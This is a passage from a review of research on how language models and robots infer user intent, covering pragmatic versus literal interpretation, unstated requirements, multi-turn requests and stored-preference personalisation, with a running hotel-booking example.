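Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic model of people, in which they choose some moves to teach and others just to reach the goal. This model predicted the teachers' routes far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They also proved that a model can be better at predicting behavior but worse for inferring goals.

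The proof uses an abstract example with nine observations, which could be nine hotel requests. Three users want somewhere cheap, and two of them write "somewhere cheap" while the third writes "somewhere nice". The other six want somewhere quiet, and four of them write "somewhere quiet" while two write "somewhere nice". Two models are the same for the first group but differ for the second. Both start with the two groups set as equally common.

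| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a user who wants quiet writes "somewhere nice" | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of the nine messages, given the users' goals | **0.0033** | 0.0008 |
| Chance that "somewhere nice" comes from a user who wants quiet | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of the nine goals, given the messages | 0.125 | **0.148** |

Model A gets the frequencies exactly right and makes the actual messages four times as probable. Yet Model B assigns a higher probability to the users' true goals, because two of the three people who wrote "somewhere nice" did want quiet. (The paper prints the last figure with one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result.)

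Model B does better here because its mistake offsets another one. Users who want quiet outnumber the others two to one, but both models treat the groups as equal in size. With the right starting proportions, Model A would reach Model B's current 0.148, and Model B would fall to 0.128. The example shows that improving one part of a model can make its inferences worse while other parts are still wrong, as they always will be with real users. It is not an argument against accurate models in general. Only the ratio between groups matters, so a model's estimates of how often people say "somewhere nice" could be badly wrong without making its inferences worse, provided they were off by the same factor for every group.

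*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that it is possible to construct small errors in a model of human behavior that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function. But it also identifies reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so that improving the model is worthwhile.

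### The case for expecting people to teach

The opposite view starts from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which defines the problem of aligning a robot with a person as a game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The paper proves that a human who acts as if alone does not play this game optimally, because giving up a little reward now to show the robot what to do can lead to more reward later.

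*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models how a robot and an imperfect human might act together. The human favors actions that lead to good results, including actions that help by informing the robot, and the robot interprets each action with this in mind. In the paper's example, a person wants soup, but the robot expects to help make salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot that doesn't consider that the person may be teaching it learns too little from the wait to ever discover that they want soup. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

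The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal in simulations with four recipes. The rationality parameter β works like α in the RSA model.

| Simulated human | Standard method | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Moderately noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Slightly noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These large gains don't contradict Milli and Dragan. The standard method pairs a robot that doesn't expect teaching with a human who doesn't teach, so Fisac and colleagues are comparing two matched pairs, and the theorem already ranks the pedagogic pair higher. The comparison leaves out a pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching, which is the case that worries Milli and Dragan. All the humans were also simulated, and they knew what the robot believed, apart from some noise.

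A user and an assistant who assume different conventions will misunderstand each other, even if both want to cooperate and reason carefully. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object is the natural convention, but pressing red for the blue one would work just as well if both sides expected it. Similarly, "somewhere quiet" could conventionally mean "quiet above all" or "quiet as well as the usual things".

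### From gridworlds to requests

A person can walk along the pavement just to get to work, but typing "somewhere quiet would be nice" has no effect except through the assistant. Every user is therefore trying to communicate something, so the "literal human" needs a different definition for requests. The nearest equivalent is a user who mentions what comes to mind without considering what the assistant will infer from what they leave out. Milli and Dragan's theorem still applies, because their proof works for any two neighboring levels of reasoning about each other. Their experimental result may not apply to requests, since people have far more practice at making requests than at teaching by walking over colored tiles.

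On this definition, the literal assistant still gives quietness more weight after a user mentions it, because users who care about noise are more likely to have it in mind. It differs from the pedagogic assistant mainly in treating the user's not mentioning price as weak evidence of how much price matters to them, since they may not have thought of it.

Later studies of language seem to favor the pedagogic side. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues had people use free-form chat messages to teach a program which colored shapes to collect. A literal version, which used only the opinions people stated, earned 34.7% of the maximum score on average. A pragmatic version earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

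The pragmatic version added two rules. It treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as approval, and after each message it lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned. The second rule is close to the exhaustive reading and may have helped, although the study didn't test the rules separately. But the study's conditions suited that rule unusually well. The teachers could see the value of every object, teaching was their only task, and they had ten rounds to correct the program. Someone who asks for a hotel may have forgotten some of their criteria and will probably book only once.

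The literal learner in these studies is also usually a weaker baseline than Milli and Dragan's literal robot. In the mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues, the literal listener followed an instruction without inferring anything about what the guide valued. The pragmatic listener did infer this, and its average future reward was 0.42 higher than the literal listener's after the 1,203 instructions. After the 1,569 descriptions, its reward was 0.07 lower, because it had allowed for exaggerations that the participants seldom made. "Somewhere quiet would be nice" is a description, so the result favors taking it at face value.

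Reading too much teaching into what someone says can also do harm. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which some speakers were thinking only of the current choice. A pragmatic listener that assumed they were also thinking of later choices generalized too far and did worse than the literal listener. An assistant that turns one request for a quiet hotel into a permanent rule makes the same mistake.

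### Users who adapt

The theorem treats people's behavior as fixed, but users can learn how an assistant interprets them. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) asked 48 people to get two robots to reproduce patterns on a grid by placing a few symbols as examples. One robot guessed any pattern that fitted the examples, while the other also considered why someone would have chosen them. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the second robot, and 77% found it easier to work with.

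Participants also changed their methods to suit the robot. Several reported marking the corners of a pattern for the blue robot but having to fill in the surrounding blank space for the white one. Pu and colleagues conclude that people naturally expect a listener to reason about their choices. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022), which reuses these data, notes that people chose informative examples even for the robot that didn't take informativeness into account. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) found similar benefits when people used examples to specify text patterns. Participants needed fewer examples with the pragmatic program and found it easier to communicate with.

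This weakens the case for literal interpretation, because a pragmatic assistant may lead users to become pedagogic, as it needs them to be. Milli and Dragan suggest the reverse, that simpler robots could be easier to teach, but the people in Pu and colleagues' study preferred the more complex one. However, they saw the robot's new guess after every symbol, so they quickly learned how it interpreted their choices. A user who asks for a quiet hotel sees one booking and may never learn that the assistant took their silence about price to mean that they didn't care about it. The assistant would have to show its assumptions for users to adapt in the same way.

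Part of the benefit may also come from good priors. When Pu and colleagues simulated an ideal speaker, the pragmatic robot needed 3.3 symbols on average. A robot that didn't reason about the speaker but had a handmade preference for simple patterns needed 3.8. An assistant that knows most travelers care about price may likewise get much of the benefit without guessing how carefully each user chose their words.

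### How rational language models expect people to be

Expecting users to be pedagogic means expecting them to be unusually thoughtful about the assistant. A related mistake is to expect them to be unusually rational about their own choices. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. By a simple standard, the rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payout. People's choices correlated with this standard at 0.48, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices, made with step-by-step reasoning, correlated with it at 0.94. When GPT-4o predicted what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

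Liu and colleagues also had models judge how strongly each of 47 choices between sets of candies suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated with people's at 0.97, because people also interpret others as if they were rational. An assistant can therefore make the same inference as a human listener and still be wrong about the user. Tests that ask human judges whether an assistant's interpretations seem sensible can miss such errors.

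Such errors can distort what an assistant learns from a booking history. In *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people departed from rationality in various ways, and wrongly assuming that they were nearly rational harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One kind of simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so they went for a nearby reward when a better one was out of sight. A robot that assumed such people were nearly rational would infer that they didn't want the better reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar error, in which a robot doesn't realize that a shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and concludes that the shopper likes the expensive one's flashy packaging. A traveler who books the first tolerable hotel on the page may likewise seem to have rejected the quieter ones further down.

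The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old, and later results are mixed. In a guessing game called the beauty contest, players do best by predicting how deeply the others will reason. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they overestimated how logically people would play. People also seem to expect models to be logical. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, the security expert Schneier quotes the abstract of an experiment in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, as players do when they expect more rational opponents. Users may therefore adjust to a language model before they have seen how it behaves.

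In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) found that models can predict some human biases. They had 1,648 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot, then asked models to predict those decisions from the preceding dialogue and the participants' demographic details. The predictions reproduced people's tendency to stay with an existing option and their sensitivity to how the chatbot described the choices. GPT-4 family models reproduced these biases better than GPT-5, so a more capable model does not necessarily model its users more realistically.

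People in that study showed some of these biases more strongly after a complicated conversation than after a few yes-or-no questions. An assistant that has questioned a user at length should therefore be slower to treat "Fine, book that one" as evidence of what the user prefers.

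## How language models fill in what a request leaves unsaid

An assistant that followed the exhaustive reading strictly would ignore price whenever the user didn't mention it. Language models seldom do this. They learn in training what people usually want, and they apply much of it without being told. This helps users whose preferences are typical, as long as the model's defaults don't change.

### Requirements that nobody stated

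In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that are missing from their instructions. They drew up 60 requirements that a developer might have, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some from prompts that developers already used and generated others with GPT-4o, through brainstorming and an examination of models' mistakes. Each requirement on the final list was considered important by at least one of three annotators.

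Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. Each requirement appeared in the same number of prompts, so the researchers could compare how often models met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when the prompt left it out. Scripts and language models checked the outputs, and the language models agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share varied widely with the type of requirement:

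| Unstated requirement | Share of cases in which models almost always met it |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Any | 41.1% |
| Conditional on the situation | 22.9% |

Format requirements, such as opening with a summary, suit almost any reader, so training can make them the default. Conditional requirements, such as warning travelers about the weather, apply only sometimes, and the model has to detect when they do. An assistant recommending hotels will therefore probably set out the options neatly, but it may miss that reception closes before the user's flight lands.

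How often a model met an unstated requirement also varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. None of these prompts mentioned the requirement, so the variation came from their other content. This suggests that when a user asks for a hotel without mentioning price, the weight an assistant gives price could depend on whether the user happened to mention quiet or breakfast.

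Model updates caused similar problems. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell by more than 20% after an update on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. Users who have learned what they can safely leave out of a request may have to relearn it after an update, without warning.

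### Why not state everything?

Listing every requirement in the prompt made models less reliable at meeting them. Models met a stated requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19, the average rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Some requirements conflicted, as when a rule about making product descriptions easy to skim clashed with other rules about format. Models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. Newer models probably handle 19 instructions better, but they can't remove a real conflict. If a user asks for a quiet, cheap and central hotel in Lisbon and there are none, the assistant can't tell from the list which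 criterion to sacrifice.

Yang and colleagues had more success when they stated only some of the requirements, using an automatic search to choose a good subset. The search tended to drop requirements that the model met anyway. Accuracy rose by 3.8%, and the prompts became 41–45% shorter. People do something similar when they mention only what a listener wouldn't assume, but developers have the advantage of being able to run hundreds of tests to find out what the model does by default.

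The experiment offers limited evidence about preferences mentioned in passing. It tested requirements that an output either meets or fails, so the results don't show how models trade one criterion against another. The prompts were also written for applications with many users, where a default has to work every time, whereas someone booking one hotel needs only one good answer.

### Research agents that answer a different question

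A deep research agent is a program that repeatedly searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. A wrong guess at the start can waste all of that work. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three such agents on questions with missing details.

The team first studied what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained something new. The researcher had added a limit, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these pairs, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as a criterion or a format, in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and graded the agents' reports against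 the original questions.

The table covers the versions in which the team removed every such detail from the question, whether the details were of one kind or several. Each range spans the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Loss of score | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 36–63% | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 26–65% | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
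| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40–60% | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Some loss was unavoidable, because no agent can recover a detail removed from the question. The size of the loss shows how far the agents' guesses were from what the original question asked. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing the severity from a question about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema did not change the score, because the agent discussed severe cases anyway.

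In both examples the agent seems to have filled the gap by assuming a typical case, much as Levinson's stereotype rule predicts a human hearer would. That assumption happened to be right for eczema and wrong for tonsils. A hotel assistant that assumes the user is an ordinary conference visitor could also be wrong.

A user would have trouble spotting the error, because a report on the wrong question looked as well sourced as a report on the right one. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly. One clue is that the agents' searches used fewer words from the user's question and more words found in neither the question nor anything the agents had retrieved. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were relying on what they had learned in training.

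The category "showed no awareness" includes every agent that never acknowledged a gap in the request, whether in its recorded reasoning or its answer, even if it guessed sensibly. The agents had no instruction to look for gaps, and at least one of them, DR Tulu, could not handle follow-up messages. Still, GPT-5.4 asked a question in fewer than one run in five even when nearly every important detail was missing.

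In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. This is probably because agents notice the gaps that are hardest to fill, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and those questions would have gone badly either way. The result therefore doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, and a stated assumption at least gives the user something to correct.

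Removing only the preferences reduced performance the least. The change was not statistically significant in five of the nine comparisons, and the agents asked about the missing preference in at most 2.1% of runs. These results are not enough to conclude that assistants can safely ignore preferences. Many of the removed preferences concerned what the answer should include, such as a comparison of strengths and weaknesses, and a grader checking for facts might not notice their absence. In a hotel search, though, a preference for quiet can determine which hotel the user gets.

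### Questions that depend on a picture

Users also leave out things they think the assistant can see. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. One person asks how to remove "this" from a ceiling, and another asks whether there are baby dragons besides "those 3". The researchers wrote an explicit version of each question that named what the user was pointing at.

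They tested 45 models on the original questions and six of those models on both versions. The explicit wording raised scores by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. With web search, GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions, still below its score on the explicit ones without search, since a search engine can do little with a question like "How do I do this?"

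Choi and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the wording rather than from the limits of the models' abilities. This slightly overstates the effect of wording, because the explicit versions also gave the models extra information. The rewritten dragon question names the game and the character who sets the task, which the model would otherwise have had to recognize from the picture. The researchers had also discarded the questions that earlier models answered easily, so the low scores don't represent everyday use.

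A pilot with 100 English questions found smaller gains of 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5 Nano, which had gained most in Korean, gained least in English. Evidently, a weak model can fill in a fair amount of what a question leaves unsaid in a familiar setting. After rewriting, missing cultural knowledge caused 19.0% of the remaining errors in Korean and 2.7% in English. An assistant may similarly predict well what visitors expect of a hotel in Lisbon, but predict badly for a town that rarely appears in its training data.

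These questions leave out what a word refers to, and that has a right answer. It is harder to infer how much a criterion matters. If a user sends a photo of a courtyard and asks for "somewhere like this", the assistant can recognize the courtyard and still not know whether the user liked the quiet, the garden or the price.

### When criteria arrive one at a time

People often mention a criterion only after the assistant has replied. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into small pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks, ranging from writing code to summarizing documents.

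One problem is to work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour. A model that answers before the next message will give three hours. That message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the answer five hours.

Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The rewording didn't cause the drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single list did 95.1% as well as with the original text. Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused trouble for the two models tested this way. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note in the later version of the paper that models even had an advantage in the gradual setting, since they could answer several times and the best answer counted.

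The models' consistency declined more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to their first attempt. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had asked for. For example, an assistant that assumes in its first reply that price doesn't matter may treat that assumption as the user's instruction by its third.

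Repeating the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%. A full recap at the end raised it to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when the model was given the complete instruction. But a final recap requires knowing which message will be the last, and real users don't announce that.

By February 2026, Laban's team had repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Stronger models have come out since. Laban suspected the loss could be greater in real use, because users change their minds.

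Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations included more requests that the user had replaced or withdrawn. Giving models a correct summary of what the user finally wanted helped, but they still did worse than with a single complete request, so losing track of the request is only part of the problem.

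The other failures occur even when the model remembers what the user said. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite could nearly always repeat a constraint that it was breaking. Under prompts that put pressure on it, the share of conversations in which it broke a constraint it could repeat rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 86.8% after the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share never exceeded 21.1%. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives an example in which the requirement was unstated. Grok 4.5 remembered that a user had a cat and knew that lilies are toxic to cats, yet it recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. The user had left the model to work out why the cat mattered. A user who mentions a partner who wakes at the slightest noise does the same.

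### A habit more than an inability

Training can remove much of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, first trained five small models to hold back or ask for details until they had enough information. This made the models hold back too often. In a second stage, the researchers trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have if given the same information in one message. On mathematics problems, this recovered 75–100% of what the models had lost. The models could already solve the problems, so training mainly had to change when they answered and how they used what they had been told.

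*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a similar result. Rewarding models for declining to answer when information is missing raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the performance loss to models misunderstanding what users mean. Adding a second model that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions also reduces the loss. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since a model that answers early has to guess what the user means.

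An early answer does less harm in a hotel search than in a mathematics problem. The film customers that Wärnestål and colleagues recorded often stated preferences after hearing search results, so showing a user the Convent may be the quickest way to learn that they mind the tram ride. The assistant then has to drop the Convent if the user objects to it.

### Tests of implicature

To fill in a request well, a model also has to infer what the user's words convey, and researchers have tested this separately. One early test used yes-or-no questions that are best answered with more than yes or no, like those that Clark's caller put to merchants. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, found that people choose the extra information to suit the questioner's goal. If a guest asks whether a hotel has a quiet room and it doesn't, a helpful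 clerk might mention one at the back of the building next door. Most models of the time failed to do this and tended to add irrelevant information. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from the GPT-3 period.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking before answering makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. Such a model would not infer from "some of the rooms are quiet" that others are noisy. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models' judgments about speakers and listeners matched less often when the models reasoned first.

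For the hotel request, the habit could help or hurt. A model that cancels the inference from "some" to "not all" might also resist the similar inference from silence about price to indifference, which would protect the user from the Convent. But it might equally fail to infer from "would be nice" that quiet isn't essential. Whether the habit extends from single words to whole requests is an open question.

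Models may make the opposite mistake when a word explicitly rules out alternatives, and read it too strictly. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a language model rated sentences containing "even" or "only". People's average ratings were 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while the model's were 1.41 and 5.00, so the model drew the same distinction more sharply. People use "only" loosely, and someone who writes "I only need somewhere quiet" may mean that they are easy to please. A model that takes "only" literally could ignore price and book them a very expensive room.

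### Firm and passing mentions

None of these experiments shows whether a model gives a criterion less weight when the user mentions it in passing. Yang and colleagues compared stated and unstated requirements in prompts, and Wen and colleagues compared questions with and without a preference. Both varied whether a detail was present, not how strongly the user expressed it. No published experiment seems to have measured how a model's output changes when a user states the same criterion casually rather than firmly.

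The closest evidence concerns opinions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far models' answers to moral questions shifted when a user disagreed, and varied how confident the user sounded. Opposing opinions shifted the answers by 12 to 13 percentage points on average. In four of the nine models that responded to opinions, the shift did not grow steadily with the user's confidence. GPT-5 mini's answers shifted most at the middle level of confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5's shifted less with each increase, and only Claude Sonnet 5's clearly shifted more with each increase.

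These models seem to detect a user's opinion more reliably than how firmly the user holds it. If they treated criteria the same way, "it must be quiet" and "somewhere quiet would be nice" could lead to much the same booking. But the comparison is loose, because a model has good reason to discount a user's confidence on a moral question, where confidence doesn't make the user right, while the user is the authority on how much they want a quiet room.

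An easy, direct test would be to offer the assistant two hotels that differ only in noise and price, and raise the price of the quieter one until the assistant switches to the other. Suppose that the quieter hotel scores 0.2 higher for quiet, and that the price scale from 0 to 1 covers €200. With the weights from the three-hotel example, an assistant that treats the mention as incidental would switch once the quieter room cost €40 more. On the salient reading it would switch at about €147, and on the exhaustive reading it would never switch. Repeating the test with "must be quiet", "would be nice" and a story about a nightclub would show how much weight each kind of mention gets. Each would need several wordings, because in the sycophancy study, rewording one hedged objection changed its effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by about 20 points.

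## How language models apply preferences they have been told

Most research on how models use preferences is about those stored from earlier conversations, not remarks in the current request. For example, an assistant might record "prefers quiet hotels" after one booking and add that line to the model's input months later. Researchers first worried that models would neglect such preferences. They now worry at least as much that models apply them where they don't belong, and have changed their tests accordingly.

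### When neglect was the error

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later question written so that a generic answer would probably conflict with the preference. In one example, a user who has mentioned disliking jazz later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where jazz attractions are popular. Each preference came in three forms: a plain statement, a choice among options the assistant had offered, and a single sentence in a longer conversation about something else. Unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations separated the preference from the question.

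Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it conflicted with the user's preference or was of no use. In the main test, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% when five turns came between the preference and the question. They also tested stronger models on questions about restaurants, with and without a sentence reminding them to consider the user's stated preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
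|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

After ten turns, the reminder brought three of these four models, all now old, close to perfect. They could still find the preference, so the problem was that they didn't use it unprompted. After 300 turns, the reminder helped less, which suggests that they also had trouble finding the preference.

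A limitation of PrefEval that matters more today is that every question comes with a preference the answer should follow, so a program that applied every stored preference to every question would score very well. Zhao and colleagues found that training on such data improves a model's score, but the data includes no examples of a preference the model should not apply.

### Ignore, support or dominate

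Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built RPEval to test both mistakes. It labels each pair of a preference and a query in one of three ways:

- **Ignore:** the preference would not improve the answer and might mislead. A liking for the color blue is irrelevant to a reading list.
- **Support:** the preference can improve the answer, but general advice is also acceptable. A liking for spicy food is a reason to include some spicy options among restaurant suggestions.
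- **Dominate:** the answer must follow the preference. Recommending steak to a vegetarian is a serious error.

Dominate resembles a hard constraint and support a soft preference, while ignore is mostly about scope. The labels say little about weight.

To build the data, Feng and colleagues wrote 20 everyday scenarios and had GPT-4.1 expand them to 100, then write about 800 short queries. For each query and each label, GPT-4.1 then wrote preferences that fit that label, about 15,000 in all. An automatic quality check left 8,255. Two people labeled about 1,000 of these without seeing the intended labels, which produced a test set of 953.

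When an annotator disagreed with GPT-4.1's label, the researchers showed that annotator the model's reasoning. They kept the item only if every annotator who had disagreed then accepted the label. GPT-4.1 therefore chose every label in the test set, and some annotators may have changed their answers because the explanation was persuasive. This affected only about 4% of the items, too few to account for the results.

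The table shows how often people and models chose the right label for a single preference. The models were prompted to decide whether and how to use that preference.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | **86%** | **100%** | **98%** |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Guessing at random among three labels would get 33% of the irrelevant preferences right. Three of the four models did worse than that, so they leaned towards using whatever they had been told. The people followed written guidelines with examples that the models didn't see, which may account for part of the gap but hardly for all of it.

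When a parent who favored high-protein food asked for vegetable dishes for a child who had started to like vegetables, GPT-4.1's written answer included chicken breast rolls, a beef salad and other dishes with added protein. Another user, who liked elegant tableware, asked for a packing list for a camping trip with a dog, and the list included a small vase for flowers.

Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. This fits the written answers, where Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, handled irrelevant preferences correctly 38% of the time and the other three did so 2% to 8% of the time. But the smallest model did worst in the labeling task, and four models from three developers are too few to establish a trend.

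### Would a user who wanted this have asked that way?

Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, applies the logic of RSA models to stored preferences. It works in five steps:

1. It considers three things the user might want for each stored preference: that the assistant ignore it, let it support the answer, or let it dominate.
2. For each of these intents, the model judges whether a user who had it would have phrased the query this way or would have needed to say more. It ranks the intents by how close the actual query comes to the one such a user would ideally have written.
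3. Separately, the model ranks the intents by how likely someone with this preference would be to have or accept each one in this situation.
4. The program adds the two ranks and picks the intent with the lowest total, breaking ties at random.
5. The model writes an answer that follows the chosen intent.

The second step stands in for the likelihood in Bayes' rule and the third for the prior. Suppose the assistant has stored "prefers quiet hotels" and the user asks, "Where should we stay in Lisbon for my sister's hen party?" A hen party suggests a lively hotel, so a user who still wanted quiet to determine the choice would have said so. The query is what someone would write if they wanted the assistant to ignore that preference this time.

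Ranks are a crude substitute for probabilities because they discard how much more likely one intent is than another. Suppose the wording ranks ignore first and support second, and the prior ranks them the other way around. Both intents then total 3, and the program picks one at random. But if the wording had made ignore ten times as likely as support, and the prior had favored support only slightly, Bayes' rule would have chosen ignore by a wide margin.

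The method still helped considerably. The table shows how often written answers used every stored preference correctly with the method and with a prompt that only reminded the model to consider whether the preferences applied.

| Model and method | One irrelevant preference | Several, all irrelevant | Several, some relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reminder | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, RP-Reasoner | **70%** | **63%** | 1% |
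| GPT-5, reminder | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5, RP-Reasoner | **72%** | **55%** | 4% |

With one preference at a time, neither model became noticeably worse at using relevant ones. But when some stored preferences were relevant and others weren't, which is probably the usual situation for an assistant with a long memory, the models still almost never handled all of them correctly (last column). With RP-Reasoner, they more often ignored all the preferences than separated the relevant ones from the rest.

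Feng and colleagues also tested the method on cases where a large commercial assistant had gone wrong, and concluded that it resolved about 80% of them. The method handled 83% of the individual preferences in those cases correctly, but an ordinary prompt already handled 55%, so the improvement is smaller than it would seem from the 80% figure alone.

### Applying more and misapplying more

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models apply a user's style preferences in messages to other people. A user may like jokes and emojis in everyday chat but would not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. The benchmark combines 10 invented users with 39 formal writing tasks, such as explaining a rental history to a tenant screening company. Each user has five preferences among about 150 stored facts. The researchers kept only cases where all three annotators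 agreed on whether a preference suited a task.

When a user's stored preferences included a comedian's perspective, one model compared an empty rental history to a salad bar at a donut convention. Another greeted a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". The table shows how often four of the ten models applied each kind of preference. For the last column, the models also received an instruction to include preferences that suited the task and leave out those that didn't.

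| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply suitable preferences more often also apply unsuitable ones more often, as if each model had a single setting for how strongly to personalize. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rates of both, and Mistral 7B had the lowest, applying 50% of the suitable preferences and 38% of the unsuitable ones.

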